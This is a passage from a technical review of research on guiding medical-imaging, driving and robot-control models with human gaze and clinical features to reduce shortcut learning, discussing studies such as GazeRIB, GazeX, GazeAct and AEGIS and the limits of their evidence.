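The gains are real but may not come mainly from removing shortcuts. At NIH they are largest for hernia and edema, which had only 191 and 268 examples among the study's 64,628 NIH scans. The generated images added thousands more, which would help even a network with no shortcuts. RoentGen's training data also included MIMIC-CXR, so that collection is not a fully independent test. PadChest is independent, and the gains there were mostly one to three points. On PadChest, Ark+ scored 0.88 for pneumonia, against 0.69 for the network with edited images. Neither network had trained on that hospital's data. Ark+ has a different design and works with sharper images, but its lead suggests that real X-rays from more hospitals may help more than edited ones from a single source.

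When Cooke and colleagues repeated the stress test, the new network's predictions for diseases they had not added changed much less. But it now tended to make the opposite error, underestimating one disease when another was present, because each edit had added only one disease. This would matter for a patient with both pneumonia and heart failure. Edits that add two diseases at once might fix it.

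### Eight readers and 80 X-rays

RoentMod teaches a network what a disease looks like without recording how doctors find it. *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses radiologists' gaze in a form of input masking, and tests how much it matters whose gaze is used. Five radiologists and three residents had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times over about three months while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

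For every reading, the researchers made a copy of the X-ray in which the parts the reader had not looked at were black. Each fixation preserves a disc with a radius in pixels of

$$r = 50 + \frac{\tau d}{10}$$

where $\tau$ is the length of the fixation, limited to 150–300 milliseconds, and $d$ is the pupil's diameter, limited to 2.5–5 millimetres. A long fixation with a wide pupil keeps a radius of 200 pixels, and a short one with a narrow pupil about 87. The image fades towards the edge of each disc, and further blurring smooths the mask.

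In the first of two training stages, the researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained all its layers on the masked X-rays. In the second, they froze everything except a new set of final layers and trained these on the 80 original X-rays, so the finished network needs neither masks nor gaze data. The baseline network skipped the first stage, so only its final layers were trained on X-rays.

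The networks had to grade lung disease from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) on 2,897 other X-rays from 1,366 patients at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. For each run, the researchers used a fifth of these to choose the best version of the network and the rest to test it. They compared 13 kinds of training: the baseline, one for each reader and four for panels of readers. With seven architectures and ten random starts for each, they trained 910 models.

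The next table gives macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the four grades) and the change in AUC on two outside collections. SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA has 6,054 studies from Spain and an international COVID-19 database, and MIMIC-Eye has 1,938 images from Boston. On both, the models only had to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, without further training.

| Gaze used in training | Masked images | Macro F1 at Emory | AUC change, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | AUC change, MIMIC-Eye |
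| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 31.2% | – | – |
| One reader (average of eight) | 680–720 | 33.0% | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three residents | 2,120 | 37.0% | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | 3,565 | 36.5% | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| Four radiologists, one resident | 3,541 | 36.5% | +2.39 | −0.58 |
| All eight | 5,685 | 38.6% | +4.24 | +0.75 |

Gaze from each of the four panels improved macro F1 significantly, by 5.3 to 7.5 points. No single reader's gaze improved it significantly, although two readers' gaze significantly improved AUC at Emory. On SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA, every panel's gaze still helped. On MIMIC-Eye, no panel differed clearly from the baseline, and single readers' gaze made the models worse on average. The best average, 38.6%, is far too low for clinical use, which is not surprising with 80 X-rays to learn from.

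The models' probabilities also improved with the panels. For distinguishing normal from abnormal X-rays at Emory, the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probability) fell from 0.103 to between 0.085 and 0.087, which is at best slightly better than the 0.087 from always predicting the overall rate of disease.

The effect depended heavily on the architecture. With gaze data from all eight readers, macro F1 rose from 32.5% to 47.2% in ResNet-18 and by 8 to 14 points in the four other convolutional networks. Swin, a transformer, stayed at 38%, though its results varied widely between runs, and the plain vision transformer fell from 24.5% to 17.1%. Knights found the opposite, that tuning on human attention worked for a vision transformer and failed for a ResNet-50. The two methods differ too much to tell which kind of network suits gaze better. Kittisut and colleagues suggest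 that thousands of masked copies of only 80 X-rays are too little data for transformers. Their vision transformer was also close to chance before any gaze training, with an AUC of 0.56, so its result is weak evidence of how gaze training affects a transformer that can already do the task.

### More readers or more images?

A bigger panel also provides more training images, which alone might explain the advantage of eight readers over one. Two comparisons suggest that the number of images isn't the only factor. The five radiologists supplied 68% more masked images than the three residents but produced a slightly smaller gain. Replacing one radiologist with a resident, with almost the same number of images, changed macro F1 by only 0.06 points. But there was only one panel of three and one of eight, and the eight-reader panel had both the most readers and the most images. A test that separated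 the two effects would draw the same number of images from one, three and eight readers.

Pooling readers' masks also gives the network more of each X-ray. One reader's mask keeps 20.6% of the image on average in unassisted readings, three readers' masks together keep 34.0%, and eight keep 45.1%. Kittisut and colleagues point out that performance levelled off sooner than coverage did. Going from one reader to three brought 71% of the total rise in macro F1 but only 55% of the rise in coverage. Greater coverage therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern, though it may explain a good part of it.

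The bigger gap is that the study's controls didn't include random masks, masks taken from other X-rays, or a network that retrained all its layers on unmasked X-rays. The baseline never adapted its early layers to X-rays, so some or all of the gain could come from that adaptation, as Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge. The single-reader networks did retrain fully and gained little, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because with equal batch sizes, one pass through the eight-reader set involves about eight times as many updates as one pass through a single reader's. The study thus shows that the whole procedure works better with several readers, but not that the readers' choice of where to look helped.

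Across readers, the gain at Emory did not predict performance elsewhere. The radiologist whose gaze brought the largest gain at Emory, 3.8 points, ranked last of the eight on both outside collections. This is a good reason not to search for the one best reader.

How much radiologists appear to differ in where they look depends heavily on the measure. In GazeRIB, the masks of two readers overlapped on average in 41% of their combined area. *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared five radiologists on 41 chest X-rays and found that their gaze paths correlated at 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. Smooth maps made from the same gaze data had an average similarity above 0.9. Such maps, centred on the lungs, would probably look alike even for different patients, so this last figure is weak evidence that radiologists use the same signs.

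### Learning the order of a reading

Radiologists often follow a fixed routine, checking the airways first, then the lungs, heart, diaphragm and so on, so that they don't miss anything. A mask that combines all the places they looked during a reading loses this order. Lee and colleagues built GazeX, a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions and writes reports about chest X-rays, and trained it on both where radiologists look and in what order.

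Their data came from REFLACX, a public set of 3,032 recordings in which five radiologists dictated their findings while an eye tracker followed their gaze. For each finding, the researchers took the fixations from the 2.5 seconds before the radiologist mentioned it and grouped them into clusters. They turned the clusters into short videos that show where the radiologist looked and in what order. GazeX learned from 2,442 recordings through three tasks:

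- Given a finding, predict the centre and outline of each cluster.
- Follow the videos of the radiologist's gaze, for single findings and whole reports.
- Put the frames of a shuffled video back in order.

For the 590 remaining recordings, the researchers gave GazeX the correct findings and asked it to predict where the radiologist had looked. The horizontal and vertical positions it predicted each correlated with the real ones at 0.63. Qwen2-VL, the general model they had built GazeX on, reached 0.44 for horizontal positions and 0.37 for vertical ones after training on boxes around the same clusters.

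GazeX also did well on tasks that don't involve gaze. It answered a large set of questions about chest X-rays with 65.1% accuracy, the highest overall among the models compared. It located described findings more accurately than general medical models, with 42% more overlap on average, and about as well as systems trained specifically on bounding boxes. Its reports had an F1 score of 0.46 for mentioning the right diseases. Most of these tests used images from the same Boston hospital as the gaze recordings. On IU X-ray, a separate public collection that GazeX wasn't trained on, it had the highest F1 score for diseases among the systems compared.

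Removing any of the three tasks made the diagnoses less accurate, and removing either of the two that teach the gaze path and its order reduced accuracy most. This suggests the tasks are useful, but each also gives the model extra practice at connecting X-rays with medical descriptions. Training with each X-ray paired with gaze recorded on a different patient's X-ray would show how much of the benefit comes from the gaze itself.

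GazeX can give a location with every finding, which Lee and colleagues present as evidence that clinicians can verify. If the model reports fluid at the base of the left lung, a radiologist can look there and agree or disagree. But the location is a prediction of where a radiologist would look, so it can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached the finding. A model could infer fluid from the patient's bed position and still point correctly to the lung base, because fluid usually collects there. The radiologist would catch a false alarm but would not learn that the model was relying on a shortcut.

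### Following a mouse instead of the eyes

Eye trackers are uncommon in reading rooms, but every workstation has a mouse. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Diagnostic Trace*, recorded the mouse movements of an experienced radiologist reading 1,000 chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and treated the places where the pointer paused as eye fixations. They also used two public datasets with eye-tracking data, one for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia and heart failure.

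Their system, VCC-Net, has two parts. One learns to predict the radiologist's attention map from the X-ray, so nobody has to record gaze when the system is in use. The other divides the X-ray into patches, connects each patch to its most similar neighbours and makes the diagnosis from the resulting graph. The distance between patches $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = D^{\text{features}}_{ij} + 2\,D^{\text{attention}}_{ij}$$

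where the first term compares what the patches look like to the network and the second compares how much attention they receive. Suppose a bright lesion resembles a bright laterality marker, with a feature distance of 0.2, but the radiologist looked only at the lesion, so the attention distance is 0.9. The total is 2.0. Another clouded patch with distances of 0.4 and 0.1 has a total of 0.6, so the lesion connects to that patch instead. A further loss term trains the feature distances to resemble the attention distances.

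This arrangement discourages the network from mixing the marker with the lesion, but the marker remains in the graph. It can still connect to other patches that nobody looked at and so influence the diagnosis.

VCC-Net was more accurate than every other system compared on all three sets. On the pneumonia and heart failure set, it reached 85.0%, compared with 83.2% for a system that needs real gaze data for each new patient. These figures are consistent with a test set of 107 images, which would make the difference two images. On the other two sets, Wu and colleagues also replaced the predicted attention maps with others, including random ones.

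| Attention map | Accuracy, collapsed lung | Accuracy, tuberculosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Random | 82.4% | 90.9% |
| Recorded from radiologists | 86.0% | 91.3% |
| Predicted by VCC-Net | 88.4% | 92.4% |
| Predicted and recorded together | 88.8% | 92.6% |

For collapsed lungs, only real attention helped. For tuberculosis, the radiologist's attention added 2.9 points and random attention added 2.5. In both cases, real and random attention differ by only a few test images, about ten of 2,200 for tuberculosis and nine for collapsed lungs if that test set has 250 images, as the rounding of the figures suggests.

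Predicted attention worked better than the radiologists' own. Wu and colleagues explain that radiologists sometimes look at harmless structures or miss a lesion, and that the prediction smooths out these errors. But the part of VCC-Net that predicts attention also learns from the correct diagnoses, so its maps may contain information about the disease that didn't come from the radiologists' gaze. Wu and colleagues trained and tested the system within each collection, so the results don't show whether it would work as well at another hospital.

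### Could the model have decided without the critical symptom?

Much of medicine works with tables of symptoms and test results instead of images. In a table, every feature already has a name, which makes it possible to ask exactly which ones a decision needed. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, do this with abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a smallest possible set of a patient's features that guarantees the model's decision. If $\Delta$ is the model and $x$ the patient, a set $E$ of the patient's features is sufficient when

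$$\Delta(x') = \Delta(x) \quad \text{for every possible patient } x' \text{ who shares the features in } E$$

and it is an explanation if no feature can be left out. Unlike an attribution map, it cannot misrepresent the model, because the definition covers every possible patient. That guarantee is also what makes it expensive. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about a million different patients, and an X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels or more.

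Sonna and Grastien apply the idea to critical symptoms, findings that clinicians consider enough for a positive diagnosis. Under medical guidelines, such symptoms determine which patients need urgent care. For each patient who has the critical symptom, they first check that the model gives a positive diagnosis. If it does, they look for an explanation of the diagnosis that leaves out the critical symptom. If one exists, they count the case as misaligned, because the model could have reached its diagnosis without that symptom.

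Suppose $C$ is the critical symptom, $A$ and $B$ are two test results, and a patient has all three. Three models that all give this patient the right diagnosis can fare differently:

| The model diagnoses the disease if the patient has | Explanations for this patient | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $C$ | $\{C\}$ | aligned |
| $C$, or both $A$ and $B$ | $\{C\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ | misaligned |
| both $C$ and $A$ | $\{C, A\}$ | aligned |

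The second model fails even though $C$ alone is enough for it to make the diagnosis, as it is for clinicians. If $A$ and $B$ are a hospital code and a type of insurance, the warning is useful. If they are two good blood tests, the model merely has a second sound basis for its diagnosis, as a careful doctor might. The third model passes although it would miss a patient who has $C$ without $A$, an error the first check finds only if the data include such a patient. The audit is therefore more useful for finding cases a clinician should look at than for judging the model.

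Someone also has to name the critical symptoms. When no expert is available, Sonna and Grastien suggest extracting candidates from the training data, since a critical symptom never occurs in a patient without the disease. They warn that these candidates need careful validation. A hospital's marker that appeared only on positive X-rays would meet the same condition, so the audit could end up treating a shortcut as a critical symptom and judging the model by it. The researchers apply their audit to data on breast cancer, heart disease and mental health.

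### Evidence from clinicians and patients

Better test scores help patients only if they lead to better decisions. None of the mammogram or X-ray studies above tested whether doctors diagnose better with a model trained on human features, and none followed patients. Makino and colleagues' radiologists worked without AI help, and Cooke and colleagues' readers judged edited images. Lee and colleagues say that prospective reader studies are still needed to measure how GazeX affects reporting speed, missed findings and false alarms.

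AI assistance could make doctors perform better or worse. Cooke and colleagues cite evidence that it can make radiologists perform worse. In some of the gaze recording sessions behind GazeRIB, readers saw an earlier AI model's output next to the X-ray. Their masks covered only 10.3% of the image in those sessions, about half as much as in sessions without AI output. The AI sessions always came last, when the readers had already seen each X-ray several times, so familiarity may explain some or all of the difference. But if AI output does narrow a radiologist's search, a model that points to the right place for one disease could make it easier to overlook another. A reader study should therefore include X-rays on which the model is wrong or incomplete, and count how often doctors notice.

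## What does human gaze bring to driving and robot control?

A radiologist can overrule a diagnostic model before anyone acts on its answer, but a self-driving car or a robot arm acts on its own output many times a second, and nobody may have time to step in when it goes wrong. Developers often train such systems by imitation, in which a network, called the policy, learns to produce the action that a human demonstrator took in each situation. The demonstrations record what the person did but not why, so the policy can learn to rely on any cue that regularly accompanies an action without causing it. Ordinary driving seldom exposes this mistake because the cue and the action nearly always occur together, but rare scenes are more likely to separate them. Gaze is attractive here because an eye tracker can record some of what demonstrators rely on while they work, without asking them to mark anything.

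### Braking because the brake light is on

Researchers call this problem causal confusion. The usual example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the driver's actions well in training, but only the second drives well on the road. The first brakes when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

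The fault is hard to spot in recorded driving, as an invented example shows. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 of every 100 frames, in one unbroken stretch, and each frame shows the light as the previous action left it. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on gets 98 frames right. It is wrong only on the frames where the driver starts and stops braking, which matter most. When this policy drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so it never brakes. Testing it on more recordings of the same driver would not reveal the fault, because it would get about 98% of those frames right too.

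Extra information can make a policy better at predicting actions but worse at driving. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game GTA-V that compared a policy given the car's recent path with one that was not. The policy with the path predicted held-out actions better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but it averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, although both figures varied widely. The likely reason is that the path shows what the driver was just doing, and repeating the last action is usually right. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

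*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning". Its recent examples include robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's position and largely ignore the instruction. The paper also mentions a rival explanation, that a policy's small errors carry it into situations the demonstrator never met. Human gaze could indicate which evidence a policy should use, but it cannot supply the missing demonstrations.

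As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues proposed training one policy that can work from any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by questioning an expert or letting the policy act. A set of $n$ inputs has $2^n$ subsets. Gaze could provide a hint about which inputs to keep with less effort.

### Gaze against a planted marker

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 15 Atari games, using 1,160 minutes of human play with eye tracking. In one version of each game, a marker on the screen showed the previous action. The training method adds a loss that pulls the activity of the network's last convolutional layer towards a map of where the player looked. Each frame's map also includes gaze from the frames just before and after it, with less weight, because players remember what they have just seen and often look at things shortly before they become important.

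The gaze-trained policies scored on average 27% higher than ordinary imitation with the marker present and 13% higher without it. In the published scores, averaged over the games, adding the marker lowered the ordinary policies' scores by about 30% and the gaze-trained policies' scores by about 22%. The gaze loss therefore improved play but left most of the harm from the marker. In the driving simulator CARLA, the same method improved on ordinary imitation by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones.

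Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove that a policy would be immune to misleading cues if the cues didn't affect where the demonstrator looks and the network's internal representation contained nothing beyond what the gaze map contains. The second condition fails in any useful policy, because a gaze map alone isn't enough to choose an action. They acknowledge that the first can fail too, since even experts get distracted.

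### Robot operators who look where they work

The largest test on physical robots is *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Twenty people remotely operated a pair of robot arms, each demonstrating 40 tasks 15 times, for 12,000 demonstrations in all. The tasks came from homes, kitchens, hospitals, laboratories and sports. Operators watched the robot's camera feed on a screen that tracked their eyes 300 times a second, so every gaze point fell directly on an image the policy would learn from.

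The operators saw one of three cameras at a time, but the policy receives all three views. The researchers therefore used measured depth and the cameras' positions to work out where each gaze point would appear in the other views, then refined the result by matching visual details. On 300 frames that a person had checked, the average error was 1.36 image patches.

Their policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, is a large pretrained model that turns images and a written instruction into movements. The gaze loss is a form of attention supervision, $\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,S)$, where $G$ is the gaze distribution over image patches and $S$ is the policy's attention. It mainly penalises the policy for neglecting places where the operator looked, because $G$ comes first in the divergence. Pani and Yang's loss for video descriptions uses the opposite order. The robot doesn't need an eye tracker after training.

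The researchers tested each policy on 18 tasks, with 100 trials per task. Half the trials used the familiar set-up. In the other half, they moved objects, changed how nearby things looked or added distractors.

| Trials | Without gaze | With gaze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar scenes | 55.8% | 66.8% |
| Altered scenes | 40.3% | 50.3% |
| All | 48.1% | 58.6% |

Success rose on every task, by between 3 points for hammering a nail and 25 points for placing a cup on a plate. The evidence for individual tasks is weaker, since only the cup task has confidence intervals that don't overlap. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs.

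The gain was measured in real robot movements, so a better-looking map alone cannot explain it. It is less clear whether the gaze-trained policy dropped any shortcuts. In the altered scenes, the ordinary policy lost 15.5 points and the gaze-trained one lost 16.5. If gaze had mainly removed reliance on irrelevant surroundings, the gaze-trained policy should have lost clearly less than the ordinary one. The results fit a simpler explanation just as well, that gaze helps the policy find small objects and contact points in any scene.

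On six of the tasks, the researchers varied the weight of the gaze loss and the source of the target maps.

| Training | Average success on six tasks |
| --- | --- |
| No gaze loss | 59.5% |
| Real gaze, weight 0.001 | 73.5% |
| Real gaze, weight 0.01 | 58.0% |
| Real gaze, weight 10 | 38.0% |
| Gaze predicted by an existing model | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Equal weight on every patch | 49.5% |

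Only the smallest weight helped, and an even smaller one might have worked better. The 73.5% is slightly inflated because it comes from the same trials that showed which weight was best. The average gain on the other twelve tasks was 8.75 points instead of 14, which is still substantial.

Training with the two targets that had no information about the scene worked worse than training with no gaze loss, which is good evidence that the content of the maps matters. But predicted gaze brought more than half of the gain without any new recordings. The researchers ran no control with real gaze from other demonstrations.

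The method also raised the success rate of a second policy, OpenVLA, from 45.2% to 55.7% on six tasks. On LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated benchmark, success rose from 57.9% to 69.6%, even though the gaze came from people who only watched the demonstrations. These starting points are low by current standards. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reached 99.6% on selected tasks from the related benchmark LIBERO-Plus with prompt engineering alone. Gaze may add less to a model that already finds the right object.

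### Learning to drive in one town and driving in another

*AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used human gaze to guide a driving policy trained with reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns by trial and error from rewards. Twenty people drove in a virtual-reality version of CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals, which produced 1.2 million frames with gaze. A network learned to predict the drivers' attention from these frames, and its predictions guided the policy's attention weights for the first 500 steps of training. After that, the policy could adjust its attention freely. The policy controlled the accelerator and brake but not the steering.

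Zhuang and colleagues trained each policy in one simulated town and tested it in another. A success means reaching the destination without a collision.

| Training | Car following, training town → new town | Left turn, training town → new town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards only | 35% → 18% | 71% → 33% |
| Imitation of human driving, then rewards | 69% → 46% | 73% → 23% |
| Rewards and human attention | 64% → 62% | 71% → 65% |

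On the left turn, all three policies did about equally well in the training town, so a developer could not have used their success rates there to choose between them. In the new town, the policy trained with human attention succeeded about twice as often as the one trained only on rewards. Attention maps suggest that the rewards-only policy had relied on the pavement rather than the oncoming car. The policy trained to copy what drivers did, but not where they looked, did worst in the new town. However, each average covers only five training runs, and the runs varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 48 points for car following with human attention.

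Four further scenarios, in which parked or waiting vehicles hide a pedestrian or another car, included better controls. Averaged over the four, policies succeeded 75.3% of the time with human attention, 56.3% without guidance and 50.8% with random maps. Guidance from class activation maps, which contain no record of where people looked, reached 71.5%. A sensible map clearly helped, but about four-fifths of the gain required no human gaze, and the remaining four points are well within the variation between runs. Human attention did have a practical advantage, because computing the activation maps roughly doubled training time.

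Even the best of these policies fails far too often for a real road. The simulator also gave them an unusual advantage by supplying images with every pixel already labelled as car, road, pedestrian and so on. When a separate network predicted the labels instead, the success rate on the left turn fell from 65% to 55%. The only real-world material was a single video, which the researchers used to show the policy's attention without having the policy drive.

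Across their 15 training runs, Zhuang and colleagues found that agreement with human attention correlated significantly with reward for the left turn but not for car following. *Humans vs. AI in Detecting Vehicles and Humans in Driving Scenarios* reports a similar association for YOLOv5s, a small object detector, which detected better when its attention was more like people's. YOLOv5s matched human experts at detecting vehicles, even partly hidden ones, but did much worse than humans at detecting people, and its attention was also less human-like on that task. The study suggests that human attention could therefore guide the design of detectors. This is worth testing, but the similarity may not cause the better detection, because a clearly visible pedestrian could both be easier to detect and draw human and model attention to the same features.

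### Predicting a driver's gaze is not driving

Many systems learn to predict where a driver will look, which is a different skill from deciding what to do. *Focus Drive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests a vision-language model, FocusDrive, on both skills in separate experiments. In the first, the model predicted recorded gaze better than earlier systems on most measures. Its predicted gaze maps correlated with the recorded ones at 0.64 in normal driving, 0.67 in safety-critical scenes and 0.52 in accidents. This shows that the model can imitate a driver's gaze, but the experiment did not test whether it would brake in time.

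The planning experiment used no recorded gaze. Software picked out risky scenes and candidate objects, then one annotator chose the object that mattered most for the decision and marked its place in the image. These annotations covered 13.1% of the training scenes. In these scenes, the model learns to name the object, point to its image patch, and state a plan, such as slowing down, before writing out the car's path for the next four seconds.

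Liu and colleagues tested the plans on 12,146 recorded scenes, using a score out of 100 that combines collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress. After training on example plans, the model scored 88.9, against 87.6 for a version that reasoned only in words. Further training with rewards raised the scores to 91.1 and 90.2. A version that wrote the object's location as ordinary coordinates instead of pointing to a patch scored 88.3 after the first stage, so about half of the 1.3-point gain at that stage came from pointing to a patch.

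The gain is small but required few annotations. It may also reflect more cautious driving, because the plan involved slowing down in 89.2% of the annotated scenes, and the final model made less progress along its route than several competitors. Liu and colleagues did not train a version with marks on the wrong objects or test whether changing the chosen object changed the plan. The stated focus could therefore explain the plan plausibly without having influenced it. The test also replays recordings, so other road users do not react to the car.

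### What a gaze recording leaves out

An eye tracker measures the direction of a person's gaze. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* (Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons why this is an incomplete record of the evidence behind a decision. Drivers take in much of the scene through peripheral vision, which no eye tracker can measure on the road. They also sometimes look straight at something without noticing it.

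*Measuring Driver Perception* (Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee, 2020) tested how well gaze shows what drivers notice on real roads in Delft. Thirteen drivers made 91 left turns at busy junctions. After each turn, they parked and tried to pick out the road users they had just encountered from a set of photographs. They had looked directly at 72.8% of the road users who were relevant to the turn and 27.8% of the irrelevant ones. They still recognised 18% of the road users who had never been within 10 degrees of their gaze. Gaze helped to predict which road users were relevant, but not which ones the driver would recognise. The test came about a minute after each turn and drivers found it very hard, so the results partly reflect memory, and some of the 18% may be lucky guesses.

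A gaze loss risks treating places the driver didn't look at as if they held no useful information. *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, a systematic review, warns against that inference. *Beyond the tracked line of sight* (Bickerdt, Wendland and colleagues, 2021) points out that drivers rely heavily on peripheral vision in sudden critical manoeuvres, so the inference may be least safe in an emergency. Attention weights sum to 1, so drawing a policy's attention towards the car ahead takes some away from a cyclist the driver was following out of the corner of an eye. That may be one reason only a very small weight on the gaze loss worked in GazeAct.

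Gaze recordings also don't show why a driver looked somewhere. A driver who looks over one shoulder for overtaking cars may fixate the guardrail, and a gaze map will then mark the guardrail as important. At a junction, the driver may look right to confirm that nothing is coming, but the recording may show a gaze point on a cyclist who is already riding away. Ahlström and colleagues recommend classifying glances by their likely purpose, which takes an analyst who knows the traffic rules and the driver's route. FocusDrive's annotator made a related judgement by choosing the object that mattered. AEGIS instead predicts where most drivers would look, which smooths out individual habits. In similar scenes, one of its participants mainly watched the roadside fence while another watched the car ahead.

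Gaze maps don't cover some inputs, such as lidar, which many self-driving cars use to measure distances with laser pulses. If lidar detects an unlit pedestrian whom the driver could not see, there is no human glance to learn from. A loss on camera attention also doesn't specify how much the policy should rely on lidar when lidar and the camera disagree. None of the gaze-trained policies here used lidar. AEGIS did about as well in the hidden-pedestrian scenarios as ReasonNet, a system with cameras and lidar, but AEGIS had the simulator's perfect labels, which ReasonNet lacked.

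Speed and joint positions are a more immediate problem, because they can reveal the previous action. FocusDrive receives the car's speed and acceleration, and the GazeAct policy receives the positions of the robot's joints. A policy could attend to the right parts of the image and still mostly continue its last movement. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method was not designed to address this kind of copying.

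When the misleading input is a separate number, a developer can remove it. Guo and colleagues did so in a system where a small network learns to correct the actions of a large, fixed one from the moments when an operator takes over. They prove that if the small network also receives the large one's intended action, its task becomes equivalent to learning the operator's whole behaviour from scratch, which requires more than a few corrections. Without that input, and after two hours of human data, the robot's success rate at plugging a connector into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%. Removing an input is harder when the policy needs it for something else, as a driving policy needs the car's speed to judge when to brake.

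## Should a model keep to human features when others predict better?

Training a model to rely on human features makes most sense when it would otherwise use a misleading cue, such as a hospital's marker or a brake light. But some features that people don't use are real signs of a patient's condition, and a model that had to ignore them would predict less accurately.

### Signals that specialists cannot see

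The best-documented example is predicting a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this, while one network reached an AUC of 0.97. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, a network trained on 84,743 photographs was right about 86.5% of new photographs from the same collection and 78.6% of those from another hospital, so most of the signal carries over. At that hospital, it did much worse on eyes with disease of the fovea, the area of sharpest vision, which suggests that part of the signal lies there.

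Nobody has yet identified which features the networks use. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, from March 2026, still calls them elusive, even after researchers tried heat maps and quantitative analyses.

Doctors don't need a network to find out a patient's sex, but the example matters because the same kind of photograph also contains medical information. The study from March 2026 cites a network that estimated systolic blood pressure with an average error of about 11 mmHg and identified cardiac complications with an AUC of 0.70. A loss that tied the network to what ophthalmologists look at might have prevented these modest results.

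The most accurate image classifiers may therefore have moved away from the features people use partly because they found others that predict better. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this but consider shortcuts an equally likely cause, because ImageNet's labels are too noisy to show whether a network has surpassed people. Medicine often has a better check, such as a biopsy or years of follow-up.

### Features that carry bias

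Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays, but Black patients in the United States report more pain on average than white patients with the same grade. Either the extra pain comes from outside the knee, or the grades miss something inside it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a network trained on X-rays from 2,877 people to predict the pain each reported. According to *Assessing Pain Research*, the network predicted pain 61% better than the usual measures and accounted for about five times as much of the racial gap in pain.

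Suppose one group reports 10 points more pain than another. If the gap is still 9 points among patients with the same grade, the grade accounts for a tenth of it. A measure that accounts for five times as much would reduce the gap to 5 points. A network trained to use only the features behind the radiologists' grades would probably have missed whatever those grades leave out.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses the knee network as a model built specifically to remedy a health disparity. Such results are uncommon, as *Assessing Pain Research* points out, and machine learning more often risks preserving or worsening disparities. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes one way this could happen. Networks can recognise a patient's racial identity from a chest X-ray, which nobody had known was possible.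 A network that could recognise race from a knee X-ray might predict more pain for Black patients without detecting anything wrong in the joint. One way to check for this is to test whether the network's scores also track pain among patients of the same race.

### What a second reader adds

Even when human features are sound, a model that shares them may be less useful as a second opinion. Let $e_D$ and $e_M$ be the shares of cancers that a doctor and a model miss, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the share that both miss as

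$$P(\text{both miss}) = e_D\,e_M + \rho\sqrt{e_D(1-e_D)\,e_M(1-e_M)}$$

If each misses 10%, this is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$:

| Error correlation | Both miss | Only one misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 0% |

If two readers make identical errors, the second finds nothing that the first missed. But independent errors can lead to more unnecessary recalls. If each reader wrongly recalls 5% of healthy women for further tests, and a recall by either is enough, together they recall 9.75% of healthy women when their errors are independent and only 5% when their errors are identical.

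Breast screening shows where real systems fall in this range. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI on the mammograms of 115,973 women in the UK. The AI flagged 25% of the interval cancers, which appear between screenings after an all-clear. One human reader and the AI together found 231 cancers that two human readers missed, but missed 40 that the two readers found.

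The published detection rates imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the AI's errors and the first human reader's, assuming the combined rate counts every cancer that either flagged. About 41% of the cancers were missed by both, compared with the 26% expected if their errors were independent. These shares are high because the study also includes cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later. Some of these were probably invisible at screening, so part of the correlation reflects hard cases rather than shared features.

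AI and radiologists still make different kinds of errors. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which a different AI system and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those radiologists missed. The study is very small, but it suggests that the AI can catch some sizable cancers that radiologists miss.

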